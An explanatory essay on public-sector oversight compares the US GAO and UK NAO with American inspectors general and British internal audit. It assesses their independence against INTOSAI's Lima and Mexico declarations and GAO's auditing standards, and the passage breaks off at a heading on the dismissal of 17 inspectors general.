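# Legislature-attached audit offices and embedded inspectors general: two designs for oversight

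## The GAO, the NAO and inspectors general: what they are and whom they serve

Most governments have offices that examine how public organisations spend money and do their work, and report what they find. Some of these offices sit outside the organisations they examine and answer to the legislature, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the UK National Audit Office (NAO) do. Others sit inside, as do the offices of US inspectors general (IGs), officials who audit and investigate the federal agencies they are based in. The United States has both designs, and Britain has its own version of each.

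An overseer is any office whose job is to examine an organisation and report on it. The principal is the person or body the overseer works for, and the overseen are the people whose work it examines. Suppose a woman owns a restaurant in a city she seldom visits and suspects that some of the takings never reach her. She could hire an accountant from another firm to read the books four times a year and report to her. Or she could put a bookkeeper in the back office, who would watch the deliveries arrive and know which supplier is related to the manager. The owner is the principal, the manager and his staff are the overseen, and the accountant or the bookkeeper is the overseer. The accountant has little reason to please the manager but sees mostly what is in the books. The bookkeeper sees far more, but he spends every day with the manager and so has more reason to please him. American inspectors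 general are in roughly the position of a bookkeeper who also answers to the manager. Such a bookkeeper has two principals, and it is hard to predict what he will do when the figures don't add up.

### Two audit offices that answer to legislatures

The British office is the older one. Parliament had authorised government spending for centuries but only weakly scrutinised how the money was then spent, according to the National Audit Office's *The early years*, a short history of public audit in Britain. William Gladstone, who ran the country's finances as Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1859 to 1866, led the reform. The *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866* merged two older bodies, one that controlled the release of public money and one that audited accounts, under a new official called the Comptroller and Auditor General.

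The House of Commons authorised spending, and the Comptroller and Auditor General released the money from the Bank of England once he was satisfied that it fell within the limits Parliament had voted. Each department then drew up a yearly account of what it had spent. Section 27 of the 1866 act required him to audit these accounts "on behalf of the House of Commons" and to establish whether vouchers or other proofs supported the payments and whether the money had gone to the purpose for which the Commons had granted it. His results went to the Committee of Public Accounts, a committee of MPs that Gladstone had set up in 1861. From the 1870s the committee also took evidence from the senior official of each department, whom the Treasury designated as its "accounting officer", a role that still exists.

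The auditor's office was outside the departments it audited and formally answered to the Commons, but the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had considerable influence over how it ran. The Treasury appointed the auditor's clerks, and he needed its approval for the forms departments used to submit their accounts. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge describes the two as natural allies, since both worried about departmental extravagance.

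The UK Parliament loosened those ties more than a century later with the *National Audit Act 1983*. The act made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons and replaced his old civil-service department with the NAO, whose staff he appointed himself. It also ended the Treasury's power to make him examine vouchers. Reformers had also complained that the auditor lacked any express power to report on whether departments got value for money, and the act gave him that power.

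Until 1921, a Comptroller of the Treasury and six auditors examined the US federal accounts from within the executive branch, as part of the Treasury Department. The First World War had driven up the national debt and left federal financial management in disarray, and Congress wanted better information and firmer control over spending, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025. The *Budget and Accounting Act, 1921* abolished the Treasury posts and transferred their duties to a new General Accounting Office, "independent of the executive departments", which a Comptroller General was to run "without direction from any other officer". The President had vetoed an earlier version of the bill over a clause on the removal of the comptroller general, according to the House Select Committee on the Budget's *National Budget System* (1921).

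The same act created a Bureau of the Budget to prepare the President's yearly spending plans, so the President gained a planning staff at the same time as Congress gained an audit staff. The act required the Comptroller General to report to Congress every expenditure or contract that broke the law, and to report on how well the departments examined their own accounts. Congress therefore already assumed in 1921 that departments would check their own spending, and it wanted someone outside them to review those checks.

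For its first quarter-century GAO mostly did clerical work on a huge scale. Agencies sent their fiscal records to Washington, and GAO staff checked whether each payment was legal and adequately documented. After the Second World War GAO stopped checking every transaction and began to review agencies' financial controls and the economy and efficiency of their operations. Britain had made a similar change in 1921. The volume of spending in the First World War had made it unrealistic to examine every transaction, so Parliament allowed the auditor to rely partly on departments' own controls and to test a sample.

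As its methods changed, GAO hired accountants, and from the 1970s also scientists, actuaries and specialists in health care and information technology. During the Vietnam War it opened an office in Saigon to monitor military spending and foreign aid. An outside auditor sometimes has to work close to what it audits, and GAO has done so while still serving Congress. In 2004 Congress changed the name from General Accounting Office to Government Accountability Office, which by then described its work better.

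GAO and the NAO both serve a legislature, but Congress has much more control over GAO's choice of topics than Parliament has over the NAO's. Congress can order GAO to investigate, and in fiscal year 2025, 96 percent of the resources that GAO put into its reviews went to work that Congress had requested or required by law. The other 4 percent went to work that the Comptroller General started on his own authority. In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General has "complete discretion" over whether to carry out a value-for-money examination. He must take the Public Accounts Committee's proposals into account, but he does not have to accept them.

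GAO is also the larger. It had 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year 2025 and puts the figure at 3,353 for 2026, while its budget request for 2027 would support 3,210. The NAO has about a thousand. For fiscal year 2026, GAO (2026) counted 663 products (mostly reports, but also testimony and other publications), 1,173 new recommendations and 47 appearances before congressional committees and subcommittees. It also credits its work with $62.5 billion in financial benefits to the government. One of the largest items, at $10.1 billion, came from Congress cancelling funds for Department of Energy loans. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes those funds as exceeding what the department was projected to use. Cancelling them improved control over the budget, but that is different from stopping money that was about to be spent.

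The head of the NAO, currently Gareth Davies, certifies the accounts of all government departments and many other public bodies, and reports to Parliament on how efficiently and effectively they have used their resources, according to the NAO's *Governance of the NAO*. A parliamentary commission appoints an outside auditor to audit the NAO's own financial statements and to examine each year whether some part of the office gives value for money.

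### Financial audit, performance audit and investigation

The work of all these offices falls into a few types. To see how they differ, suppose a health ministry spends 50 million on vaccines.

In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether the ministry really paid 50 million, whether its records support the figure, and whether the legislature had voted the money for vaccines. Auditors checked the same things in 1866. The auditor tests a sample of payments and the controls meant to catch errors, then gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are reliable. An opinion without reservations is called "clean".

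A performance audit, which the British usually call a value-for-money audit, is about results. The 1983 act lists economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Economy concerns the cost of inputs, such as whether the ministry could have bought the same doses for less. Efficiency is the relation between inputs and outputs, so the auditor might count how many injections the clinics gave per nurse, or how many doses they threw away. Effectiveness is whether the programme achieved its aim, in this case whether fewer people fell ill.

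Parliament has barred the Comptroller and Auditor General from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives, so he could criticise how the ministry ran its vaccination campaign but not its decision to have one. This limit is hard to keep to, because if an auditor finds that a programme has spent heavily for years and come nowhere near its aim, readers will draw their own conclusions about the policy.

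An investigation usually starts from a suspicion about particular people or a particular event, for example that a ministry official took money from a vaccine supplier. The investigator generally has to find out who did what, and collects evidence that may have to stand up in court or at a disciplinary hearing. An auditor, by contrast, can report that a ministry's purchasing controls are weak without accusing anybody.

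GAO (2026) released both kinds of audit on 16 November. One was an audit of the financial statements of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Another was a performance review of federal prisons, which called for better reviews of natural deaths and better communication with families. Some work falls between the types. In August 2026 GAO examined the savings that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had posted online from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that the website overstated the savings from leases by more than $80 million. The auditors were checking figures, as in a financial audit, but the figures were public claims about performance rather than part of any agency's accounts.

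GAO also does some investigations and has had a team of professional investigators since 1986. But the offices of the inspectors general do most of the federal government's investigations of itself.

### Inspectors general and their two principals

Federal agencies had internal auditors and investigators long before they had modern IGs. In *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2023), Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes early prototypes at the State Department in 1959 and the Department of Agriculture in 1962. The turning point came at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement in the department's programmes, and weaknesses in the units that should have caught it. In 1976 a House committee recommended that the department put all its audit and investigation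 units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and have no responsibility for running programmes. Congress established an IG on that model the same year and another at the Department of Energy in 1977.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the idea to 12 large departments and agencies. It gave IGs three purposes: to audit and investigate the agency's programmes, to recommend policies that make them work better and prevent fraud, waste and abuse, and to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems and of progress in fixing them. The modern IG began as a reform of internal audit. Congress combined units that already existed inside the agencies, separated them from programme managers, and made them report to Congress as well as to the agency head.

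As of February 2023, there were 74 statutory IGs. Cabinet departments and larger agencies had 33, and smaller bodies such as boards and commissions had 31. Another seven were permanent IGs under separate laws, including those at some intelligence agencies. The remaining three were special IGs, whom Congress creates to oversee a temporary activity and whose offices close when it ends.

Together these offices are much bigger than GAO. Johnson and Newcomer, in *U.S. Inspectors General*, put their combined staff at over 13,000 and their combined budget at $2.7 billion for 2016. The offices vary widely in size. Among the six they studied closely, some had several hundred employees and one had fewer than 25. In fiscal year 2017 the IGs issued 3,828 audit and evaluation reports, and their work led to 14,562 prosecutions, civil actions, personnel actions and debarments (bans on contractors from federal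 business). A typical news story from this work was about patent office employees who had cost the government millions by skipping work. IGs also reported $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries for the year, but Johnson and Newcomer caution that such measures may overstate IGs' impact in some respects and understate it in others.

GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) sets out the rules for an IG's relationship with the agency head. The IG reports to the head and is under the head's general supervision. If the IG is a presidential appointee, the head may delegate that supervision only to the agency's second-in-command, which keeps the officials who run particular programmes from becoming the IG's boss. The head has much less control over the IG than over other subordinates. Apart from limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement, the head cannot stop the IG from starting,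 carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation. The IG decides which investigations and reports are necessary and has authority over the office's own staff.

An IG reports to Congress through the agency head. Every six months the IG gives the head a summary of the office's work, and the head has 30 days to send it to the congressional committees. The head may attach comments but may not change the text. If the IG reports a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the head must forward that report within seven days. In both cases the agency's leadership reads the criticism before Congress does. This has some value for Congress, which gets the agency's reply along with the finding, but it also gives the head time to prepare for the political consequences.

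People in the field describe the IG's position as walking a barbed wire fence. Johnson and Newcomer use the image to describe the strain of balancing pressure from the agency's leadership against pressure from Congress, while staying independent of both and useful enough that managers act on the advice. Their evidence is six case studies from 2014 and a 2016 survey that 26 IGs answered, about a third of the total. This shows how IGs understand their job, but not how often one principal prevails over the other. The strain follows from the law in any case, since an agency head mostly wants to hear about problems early and in private, while members of Congress often want them made public.

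The Comptroller General sets the auditing standards that IGs must follow, and GAO audits individual IG offices when members or committees of Congress ask. Since 2008 GAO has also had its own statutory IG, whom the Comptroller General appoints, to investigate misconduct and waste inside GAO. Congress evidently thought that even an office outside the executive needed internal oversight.

### Internal audit in Britain

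Britain has no inspectors general of the American kind. Its embedded overseers are internal auditors, who examine the organisation they work in and report to its leadership. Most central government departments get theirs from the Government Internal Audit Agency, which the Treasury set up in 2015 as one of its executive agencies. The agency's auditors review how a department manages its risks and whether its controls work, and each year they give the accounting officer an overall opinion.

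The accounting officer is normally the department's most senior civil servant, and the Public Accounts Committee questions this official about the department's spending. The internal auditors' findings can therefore reach Parliament, but mainly through the accounting officer. The auditors themselves have no duty to report to MPs and do not normally publish their reports.

This is close to the arrangement that the House committee recommended for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976, in which auditors run no programmes and report to the top of the department. Britain has not taken the further step that the US Congress took of having them report to the legislature as well. Leaving that out has some merit, because staff may speak more freely to an auditor whose report will stay inside the department, and an accounting officer who wants to hear bad news early has good reason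 to use the service well. But an accounting officer who doesn't want to hear it can ignore a report, and Parliament may then learn of the problem only when the NAO comes across it.

The table sets the four offices side by side.

| Office | Location | Principal | Main product | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (US) | Outside the executive, in the legislative branch | Congress | Public reports with recommendations | Do federal prisons review deaths in custody properly? |
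| National Audit Office (UK) | Outside the executive, attached to the House of Commons | House of Commons | Certified accounts and value-for-money reports | Did the department spend the money as Parliament intended, and spend it well? |
| Inspector general (US) | Inside the agency | Agency head and Congress | Audit reports, investigations and a six-monthly report | Is anyone defrauding this agency or wasting its money? |
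| Government Internal Audit Agency (UK) | Treasury agency whose auditors work within departments | Each department's accounting officer | Internal reports and a yearly opinion | Do this department's controls work? |

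## What independence means in the Lima and Mexico declarations

Location alone doesn't settle whether an auditor is independent, because one outside a department may still depend on it for money, and one inside may be free to choose what to examine. The most widely used definition of independence comes from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's highest public audit body, such as GAO or the NAO. Thirty-four SAIs attended INTOSAI's first congress, in Cuba in 1953, and the organisation now has 195 full members, according to Du's *Dedication to XXV INCOSAI*.

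INTOSAI's members set out their view of independence in two short documents, adopting the Lima Declaration by acclamation in 1977 and the Mexico Declaration in 2007.

### Organisational, functional and financial independence

INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019), the current text of the older document, acknowledges early on that state institutions "cannot be absolutely independent" because they are part of the state. An audit office depends on public money and works under laws that politicians can change. In practice, its independence depends on which pressures the law protects it from, and the declaration covers pressure on the auditors, their work and their budget.

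The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices, mostly in poorer countries, summarises three kinds of independence in *What is SAI Independence*. Organisational independence means that the people who run the audit office take no instructions, nobody can dismiss them arbitrarily, and the head has authority over the staff. Functional independence means that the law lays down the office's audit powers, and the office sets its own programme and drafts its own reports. Financial independence means that the office can apply for funds directly to the body that adopts the national budget, usually parliament, and can spend what it gets as it sees fit.

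Suppose a minister doesn't want anyone to look closely at a port his government has just built. He could sack the head of the audit office, order the office to audit schools this year instead, or ask the finance ministry to leave it too little money to send anyone to the port. Each kind of independence blocks one of these moves, but the minister needs only one of them to work. Even an auditor with a secure job and a free choice of topics can do little to examine the port if she can't pay for the trip.

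The declaration also calls on countries to put the audit office and its independence in the constitution, and to have a supreme court protect them. Neither the United States nor Britain does this. An ordinary statute established GAO, and Britain has no single written constitution that could include the NAO.

### Internal and external audit

Much of the argument over inspectors general depends on how Section 3 of INTOSAI's Lima Declaration defines internal and external audit. A department or institution sets up an internal audit service within itself, while an external audit service is not part of the structure of the bodies it audits. In a restaurant, for example, the bookkeeper on staff would be an internal auditor and a visiting accountant would be an external one. The declaration defines supreme audit institutions as external.

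Under the same section, internal auditors "necessarily are subordinate to the head of the department" in which they work. By writing "necessarily", INTOSAI treated subordination as a consequence of working inside a department rather than a fault that better drafting could remove. It still asked that they be functionally and organisationally independent "as far as possible" within each country's constitutional framework. It did not mention financial independence there, presumably because a unit inside a department normally gets its money from the department's budget.

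Britain and the United States have interpreted "as far as possible" very differently. British internal auditors report only to the department's leadership. Congress gave inspectors general much more independence by having them report to it as well, though they remain partly subordinate to the agency head, who has general supervision over them.

The last paragraph of Section 3 of the Lima Declaration gives the external auditor the task of examining whether internal audit is effective. If it is, the two should divide the work, though the external auditor keeps the right to audit everything. Suppose a ministry makes two million benefit payments a year, and its internal auditors have tested 4,000 of them. The external auditor could retest 200 of those. If her results match theirs, she can rely on the rest of their sample and spend her time on the computer system that calculates the payments.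 If they don't match, she has to draw her own sample and has a finding to report about the internal auditors.

This arrangement partly makes up for the internal auditor's weakness. A department head can pressure the auditors who work for him, but he takes a risk in doing so if an outsider will later check their work. The arrangement also means that INTOSAI saw the two kinds of audit as complementary. It expected a country to have both, with the external auditor checking the internal one, much as the US Congress had arranged in 1921.

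A legislature can also put pressure on an audit office that works for it. Section 8 of the declaration accepts that an SAI may act "as an agent of Parliament" and perform audits on its instructions, but legal independence is supposed to leave the office "a very high degree of initiative and autonomy" even then. Section 13 lets the office set its own programme but preserves the right of certain public bodies to request particular audits, without limiting how many. GAO does nearly all its reviews at Congress's request or on its orders. That probably complies with the wording of both sections, but it is harder to say that GAO has a very high degree of initiative.

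The Lima Declaration does not require an audit office to be attached to a parliament. The office must report every year to parliament "or any other responsible public body", and the report must be published. That wording allows for countries such as France, whose supreme audit institution is a court.

### The eight principles of the Mexico Declaration

Thirty years of use had shown that general statements about independence left a lot to interpretation. The second document, INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), has eight principles, most of them with provisions on how to apply them:

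1. A legal framework that works in practice. Legislation must spell out in detail how far the office's independence extends.
2. Security for the head of the office. The procedures for appointment and removal must keep the head independent of the executive. The term must be fixed and long enough that the head need not fear retaliation, and nobody may prosecute the head for carrying out normal duties.
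3. A broad mandate and full discretion. The office may audit the use of public money and the collection of revenue, and may examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness, but normally not policy itself. Neither the legislature nor the executive may direct its choice of topics or its management. Its staff must take no part in running the bodies they audit and must not get too close to them.
4. Unrestricted access to information. The office needs powers to get all necessary documents promptly and directly.
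5. The right and duty to report, at least once a year.
6. Control over reports. The office decides what they contain and, unless the law sets a date, when they come out. It may publish them once the proper authority has received them.
7. Follow-up. The office sends its recommendations to the legislature or to the audited body's governing board, and keeps its own system for checking what the audited body has done about them.
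8. Enough money and staff. The executive must not control the office's resources. The legislature has to see that they are adequate, and the office can appeal to it directly if they are not.

These principles depend on each other. The IMF, which lends to governments and reviews how they manage public money, gives the example of an audit office that has a wide mandate but can't afford to carry it out. Publishing a report may likewise achieve little if nobody follows up on its recommendations.

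INTOSAI's members described the Mexico Declaration's application provisions as ideal and conceded in the preamble that "no SAI currently meets all of these application provisions". An office that falls short on one of them is therefore not necessarily a sham. But a government that wants to keep control of its auditor can point to a respectable country with the same defect. The declaration is more useful for finding weaknesses in an office's independence than for deciding whether the office is independent.

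The Mexico declaration is stricter than the Lima declaration about independence from the legislature. Its principle 3 rules out direction from the legislature as well as from the government. Under principle 6, the audit office "may accommodate" audit requests from either, which implies that it could also decline them. GAO, by contrast, cannot decline an audit that a statute requires.

Mkhitaryan, a board member of Armenia's Audit Chamber, points out in *Independence through Governance* that most of the principles are about what parliaments and governments must do or refrain from doing. This is a fair criticism. Principle 3 does tell auditors to keep their distance from the people they audit, but an office could have every legal protection and still be timid or not very good at its work.

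### The structural tests in GAO's auditing standards

American government auditors, including IGs, have a more exacting set of rules in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) describes the current edition, which applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. This edition mainly changed the rules on how audit offices manage the quality of their work and kept the previous edition's tests of structural independence.

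Under these standards, independence has two components. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no cause to doubt that judgement. Auditors must look for threats to either, including familiarity threats, which come from a long or close relationship with the people under audit, and structural threats, which come from where the audit office sits in government. If no safeguard reduces a threat to an acceptable level, the auditors must decline the audit or stop it. If the law requires them to continue, they must disclose the problem in their report. The Mexico Declaration does not attach such consequences to a failure of independence.

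Under the standards, an external audit organisation can deal with the structural threat by belonging to a different level or branch of government from the body it audits, as GAO does when it audits the executive. Failing that, it can qualify through the way its head is appointed and removed. For instance, it qualifies if someone other than the legislature appoints its head, provided that the legislature confirms the appointment, oversees or approves any removal, and receives the reports.

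An organisation that meets neither test can still qualify if the law gives it all seven of these protections:

- The audited body cannot abolish it.
- If its head loses the post, the agency must tell the legislature and give the reasons.
- The audited body cannot interfere with the start, scope, timing or completion of an audit.
- The audited body cannot interfere with the reports.
- The office reports regularly to a legislature or another independent governing body.
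- The office alone hires, promotes and dismisses its staff.
- The office has access to the records and people it needs.

GAO's Yellow Book treats an audit organisation as internal if it reports only to senior management inside the audited body, and as external if it also reports to outsiders. The relevant paragraphs do not name inspectors general, but an IG also reports to Congress and is therefore external under this definition. Section 3 of the Lima Declaration would make the same official internal, because it classifies auditors by where they are located rather than by who receives their reports.

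A presidentially appointed IG comes close to passing the test on appointment and removal. The President appoints the IG, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the IG's reports go to Congress. Removal is less clear, because the President must notify Congress in advance and explain the reasons, but it is debatable whether receiving a notice counts as oversight. The seven protections are less strict on this point, since they require only that someone report the removal and its reasons. But they also require that the agency be unable to interfere with any audit, and some agency heads may stop an IG's work on national security or law enforcement grounds. Neither the test nor the seven protections, then, clearly establishes that such an IG is independent.

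Auditors who report only to management can count as independent when reporting internally. They must answer to the head or deputy head of the organisation or to its governing body, and be outside the management line of the unit they audit. Britain's departmental auditors would roughly fit this category if the American rules applied to them.

GAO and INTOSAI also disagree about independence from the legislature. GAO's own auditing standards, the Yellow Book, require auditors to be independent of whoever is responsible for the programme under audit, but not of whoever asked for the audit. Congress can therefore order any number of audits without reducing GAO's independence under those standards.

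### Scoring GAO, the NAO and an inspector general

In the table, 1 means the office meets the principle, 0.5 means it partly does, and 0 means it does not. These are judgements about the legal position, not official scores.

| Mexico principle | GAO | NAO | Presidentially appointed IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal framework | 1: statute sets out powers and tenure | 1: acts of Parliament do the same | 0.5: detailed statute, but the President bypassed its notice rule in 2025 |
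| 2. Security of the head | 0.5: 15-year term and strong protection from removal, but the President nominates | 0.5: single ten-year term and removal only by both Houses, but the Prime Minister proposes the name | 0: the President appoints and can remove; no fixed term |
| 3. Mandate and discretion | 0.5: wide remit, but Congress sets most topics | 1: wide remit and "complete discretion" over value-for-money work | 0.5: chooses topics, but within one agency and with security exceptions |
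| 4. Access | 0.5: broad right to records, weaker for foreign intelligence | 1: right to the documents it reasonably requires | 1: right to the agency's records |
| 5. Right and duty to report | 1: reports to Congress | 1: reports to the Commons | 1: reports every six months |
| 6. Control over reports | 1: decides content and publishes | 1: decides content and publishes | 0.5: the head cannot change the text but gets the six-monthly report first |
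| 7. Follow-up | 1: tracks its recommendations and testifies on them | 1: the Public Accounts Committee questions officials | 1: tells Congress what the agency has fixed |
| 8. Money and staff | 1: Congress sets its budget | 1: a parliamentary commission reviews its budget | 0.5: controls staff, but the budget request passes through the executive |
| Total | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Several of these marks are debatable. GAO would get a full mark for discretion under Lima's view that an auditor may act on parliament's instructions. The NAO could get a full mark for the security of its head, because the Prime Minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by convention an opposition MP, on the appointment. But a British government usually commands a majority in the Commons, so protections that depend on a Commons vote are weaker against the executive than they look. GAO's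 half mark on the same principle seems about right. An online scorecard, *Government Accountability Office*, also classes the Comptroller General's appointment as mixed between branches, and the post fell vacant at the end of 2025.

The IG's mark for access is also debatable. Security exceptions can limit what an IG sees, but only in some departments, and the IG has already lost half a mark for them under principle 3.

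The totals are the least useful line of the table, because adding up the marks assumes that strength on one principle makes up for weakness on another, which is often untrue. The IG gets full marks for access and none for security of tenure, but an official whom the President can dismiss may hold back in reports, even with access to every file. The test is also somewhat unfair to IGs, because INTOSAI wrote the principles for national audit offices and asked only that auditors inside a department be as independent as possible. An IG does well by that easier standard. A British internal auditor would score much lower than an IG on the same list of principles.

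### How independent audit offices are across the world

The World Bank has its own index of SAI independence, which gives a total score between 0 and 10 based on ten indicators, including financial autonomy, staffing autonomy and access to records. El-Chami explains in *Perspectives from the World Bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index* that the assessors combine documents with professional judgement and justify each score in writing. Reviewers of the method included experts from IDI and from two audit institutions, GAO and the French Court of Accounts.

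The first edition, the World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index* (2021), covered 118 audit offices. Only those of South Africa and Seychelles met every indicator, according to TimesLIVE's *World Bank praises SA audit institutions for 'very high independence'* (2021). This result is less surprising because the Bank left out the United States, Canada, the EU countries, Australia and New Zealand. Only 22 of the 118 offices fully met the standard for staffing autonomy, according to the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*. The latest edition, the World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2023), covered 120 countries and again found the main weaknesses in staffing and finances.

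INTOSAI's stocktaking report relies on what audit offices say about themselves. For the 2023 edition, 166 offices answered questions that follow the Mexico principles, and their average score was 73 out of 100, according to IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023). It was the third edition in a row to report a decline, but the score fell by only one point among offices that had also answered in 2020. IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) plans the launch of the next survey for 2026, so these remain the latest figures.

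The survey shows a gap between law and practice. The law sets conditions for appointing the head in 92 percent of cases and protects the head's tenure and immunity in 80 percent. But only 46 percent of the offices said they had full access to information, and only 43 percent had a legal right to appeal to a supreme court or similar body against executive interference. Financial and administrative autonomy averaged 62 points, four fewer than in 2020. About three-quarters of the offices first send their budget to the finance ministry, which settles the figure before the legislature sees it.

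Ten percent of the offices reported undue interference with their head between 2021 and 2023, while 44 percent reported interference with their budget, such as cuts or late payments. If those figures are roughly right, a government that wants to restrain its auditor is much more likely to interfere with the office's budget than with its head. I would not rely on the exact ratio, because an office may count as interference a cut that every ministry received that year, and an audit head under real threat may not fill in the questionnaire.

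The figures also can't show what independence achieves. The World Bank reports that countries with more independent audit offices have less corruption and better financial management, but such countries also tend to have stronger institutions generally. Analysts working with IDI's earlier data had trouble establishing direct causal relationships between broader trends, such as democracy, and the performance and independence of audit offices.

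Audit offices can report threats to their independence to IDI, which runs a mechanism for responding to them. By early 2026 they had reported 48, according to IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Independent SAIs* (2026). OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) gives only 18 cases for 2018 to 2025. Presumably the two count different things, and neither includes threats that offices didn't report.

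The same OECD/IDI report is the most direct attempt so far to study the parts of independence that the law leaves out. Its teams visited Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Liberia, Morocco and Paraguay, and surveyed audit offices elsewhere. Of the main factors that audit offices named as strengthening their independence, 58 percent were informal, such as trust and working relationships with other institutions. That figure is a share of the factors named, not of independence itself, which nobody knows how to measure. According to the report, attempts to weaken an audit office often begin with attacks on its credibility, and an office that people trust is riskier to attack.

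### Who wrote the declarations, and whom they bind

Auditors wrote both declarations, and in them they ask for secure jobs, their own budgets and freedom from instructions. They stand to gain from these requests, so the declarations deserve some suspicion. INTOSAI's Lima Declaration also has a clause on pay, which should be "commensurate with the special requirements of such employment". Neither declaration is legally binding on governments.

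The declarations do serve the interests of the auditors who wrote them, but the case for protecting auditors from the people they audit doesn't depend on who makes it. The declarations also require auditors to publish their findings, follow professional standards and a code of ethics, and stay out of management. A stronger criticism is that they give less guidance on what should happen when a well-protected auditor does poor work. In Britain, Parliament's commission addresses this by appointing an outside auditor to examine the NAO.

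The declarations are also not binding, though governments have endorsed them weakly. The UN General Assembly took note of both in resolutions of 2011 and 2014 and encouraged member states to apply them. INTOSAI (2013) called the earlier resolution "a veritable milestone". But the Assembly encouraged states to apply the declarations "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", a condition INTOSAI reproduces in the preamble to the Mexico text. A finance minister could cite this condition to defend his control of the auditor's budget.

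More pressure comes from lenders and donors. The IMF's Fiscal Transparency Code treats an independent audit institution as necessary for adequate assurance that a government's financial statements are reliable. World Bank staff use their index when they design projects. A poor assessment can have practical effects for a country that borrows from these institutions, but it poses much less risk to the United States and Britain.

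At their congress in Egypt in October 2025, INTOSAI's members again recommended stronger independence. Their *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025) also backed the Global Project on SAI Independence, the joint programme behind the 2026 study of informal factors. Du's *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV* describes decisions to set up a task force under the NAO to plan INTOSAI's work for 2029 to 2034 and to formally recognise an association of audit courts. None of the decisions it describes changes the Lima or Mexico texts.

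## Who can appoint, remove and defund the overseer

An audit office that answers to a legislature has an obvious attraction: the officials it examines should be unable to sack its head or cut its budget. The argument for that design has four steps:

1. An overseer goes easier on the people it examines if they can dismiss it or starve it of money.
2. The President heads the federal agencies and can dismiss their inspectors general.
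3. A legislature is not the body under audit, so it has no reason to weaken the auditor.
4. The overseer should therefore belong to the legislature.

Events in Washington since January 2025 have confirmed the claim about the President. They have also shown that a legislature may have its own reasons to weaken an auditor, especially when the President's party holds the majority.

### How the power to dismiss weakens oversight

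An overseer who fears for her job may leave an awkward finding out of a report. But the power to dismiss would matter even if no overseer did that, because the people under examination could keep replacing overseers until they found one who wrote softer reports.

Overseers without job security do not always hold back criticism. René Rocque, the Education Department's acting IG, had no security in the post but told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. President Trump later put someone else in charge of the office, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). The case looks more like an overseer being replaced than one being silenced by fear, but the timing doesn't prove Trump's motive, and he also replaced the acting heads of two other IG offices.

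Cutting an audit office's budget weakens it more slowly than removing its head, and attracts less notice. An office with half its staff can publish fewer reports that are just as blunt as before, and nobody can point to the audits it never started. This may be why many more audit offices reported interference with their budgets than with their heads in INTOSAI's 2023 survey.

### The rules for the three offices

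| | Comptroller General (GAO) | Comptroller and Auditor General (NAO) | IG of a large department | IG of a smaller body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates and Senate confirms; a commission of Congress recommends names | Monarch appoints after a Commons vote; Prime Minister proposes the name with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair | President nominates and Senate confirms | The body's own head or board, in most cases |
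| Term | Single 15-year term | Single 10-year term | No fixed term | Usually no fixed term |
| Removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress for stated causes | A vote of both Houses of Parliament | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons | Usually the head, after the same notice; a board needs a two-thirds majority |
| Budget | Congress | House of Commons, on an estimate from the Public Accounts Commission | Congress, after the agency and the White House have seen the request | Often part of the body's own budget |

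The Comptroller General is hard to remove. A joint resolution for removal must name a cause, such as permanent disability, neglect of duty or a felony, and it needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature. In the Senate, it would normally also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. If the President vetoes the resolution, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

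Appointing a Comptroller General is much easier than removing one, since a simple majority of the Senate can confirm a nominee. A President whose party has 53 senators could install an ally without any votes from the other party. If the other party then won 53 Senate seats, it would need seven more senators, the House and probably the President to remove the appointee. The rules that protect a good auditor from a hostile majority would also protect a partisan one throughout the 15-year term.

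In Britain, a simple majority in each House can remove the Comptroller and Auditor General without stating a cause. A government could usually win that vote in the Commons but would have more trouble in the House of Lords, where no party normally has a majority.

Britain had no fixed term until 2011. Parliament introduced the ten-year limit after Sir John Bourn, who had held the post for twenty years, left in 2008 amid criticism of his travel expenses. A single term makes sense for both countries because an auditor who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please those who make the appointment, and the fixed end date limits the damage from a poor choice.

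American IGs in smaller bodies have the weakest formal protection, because the head of the organisation they examine usually hired them and can dismiss them. The head of a large department has no such power over a presidentially appointed IG. A President may want someone in the Agriculture Department who will tell him if its officials are stealing, and he is a fairly good protector of an IG doing that kind of work. He has less reason to protect an IG who is investigating something he ordered.

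### The dismissal of 17 inspectors general

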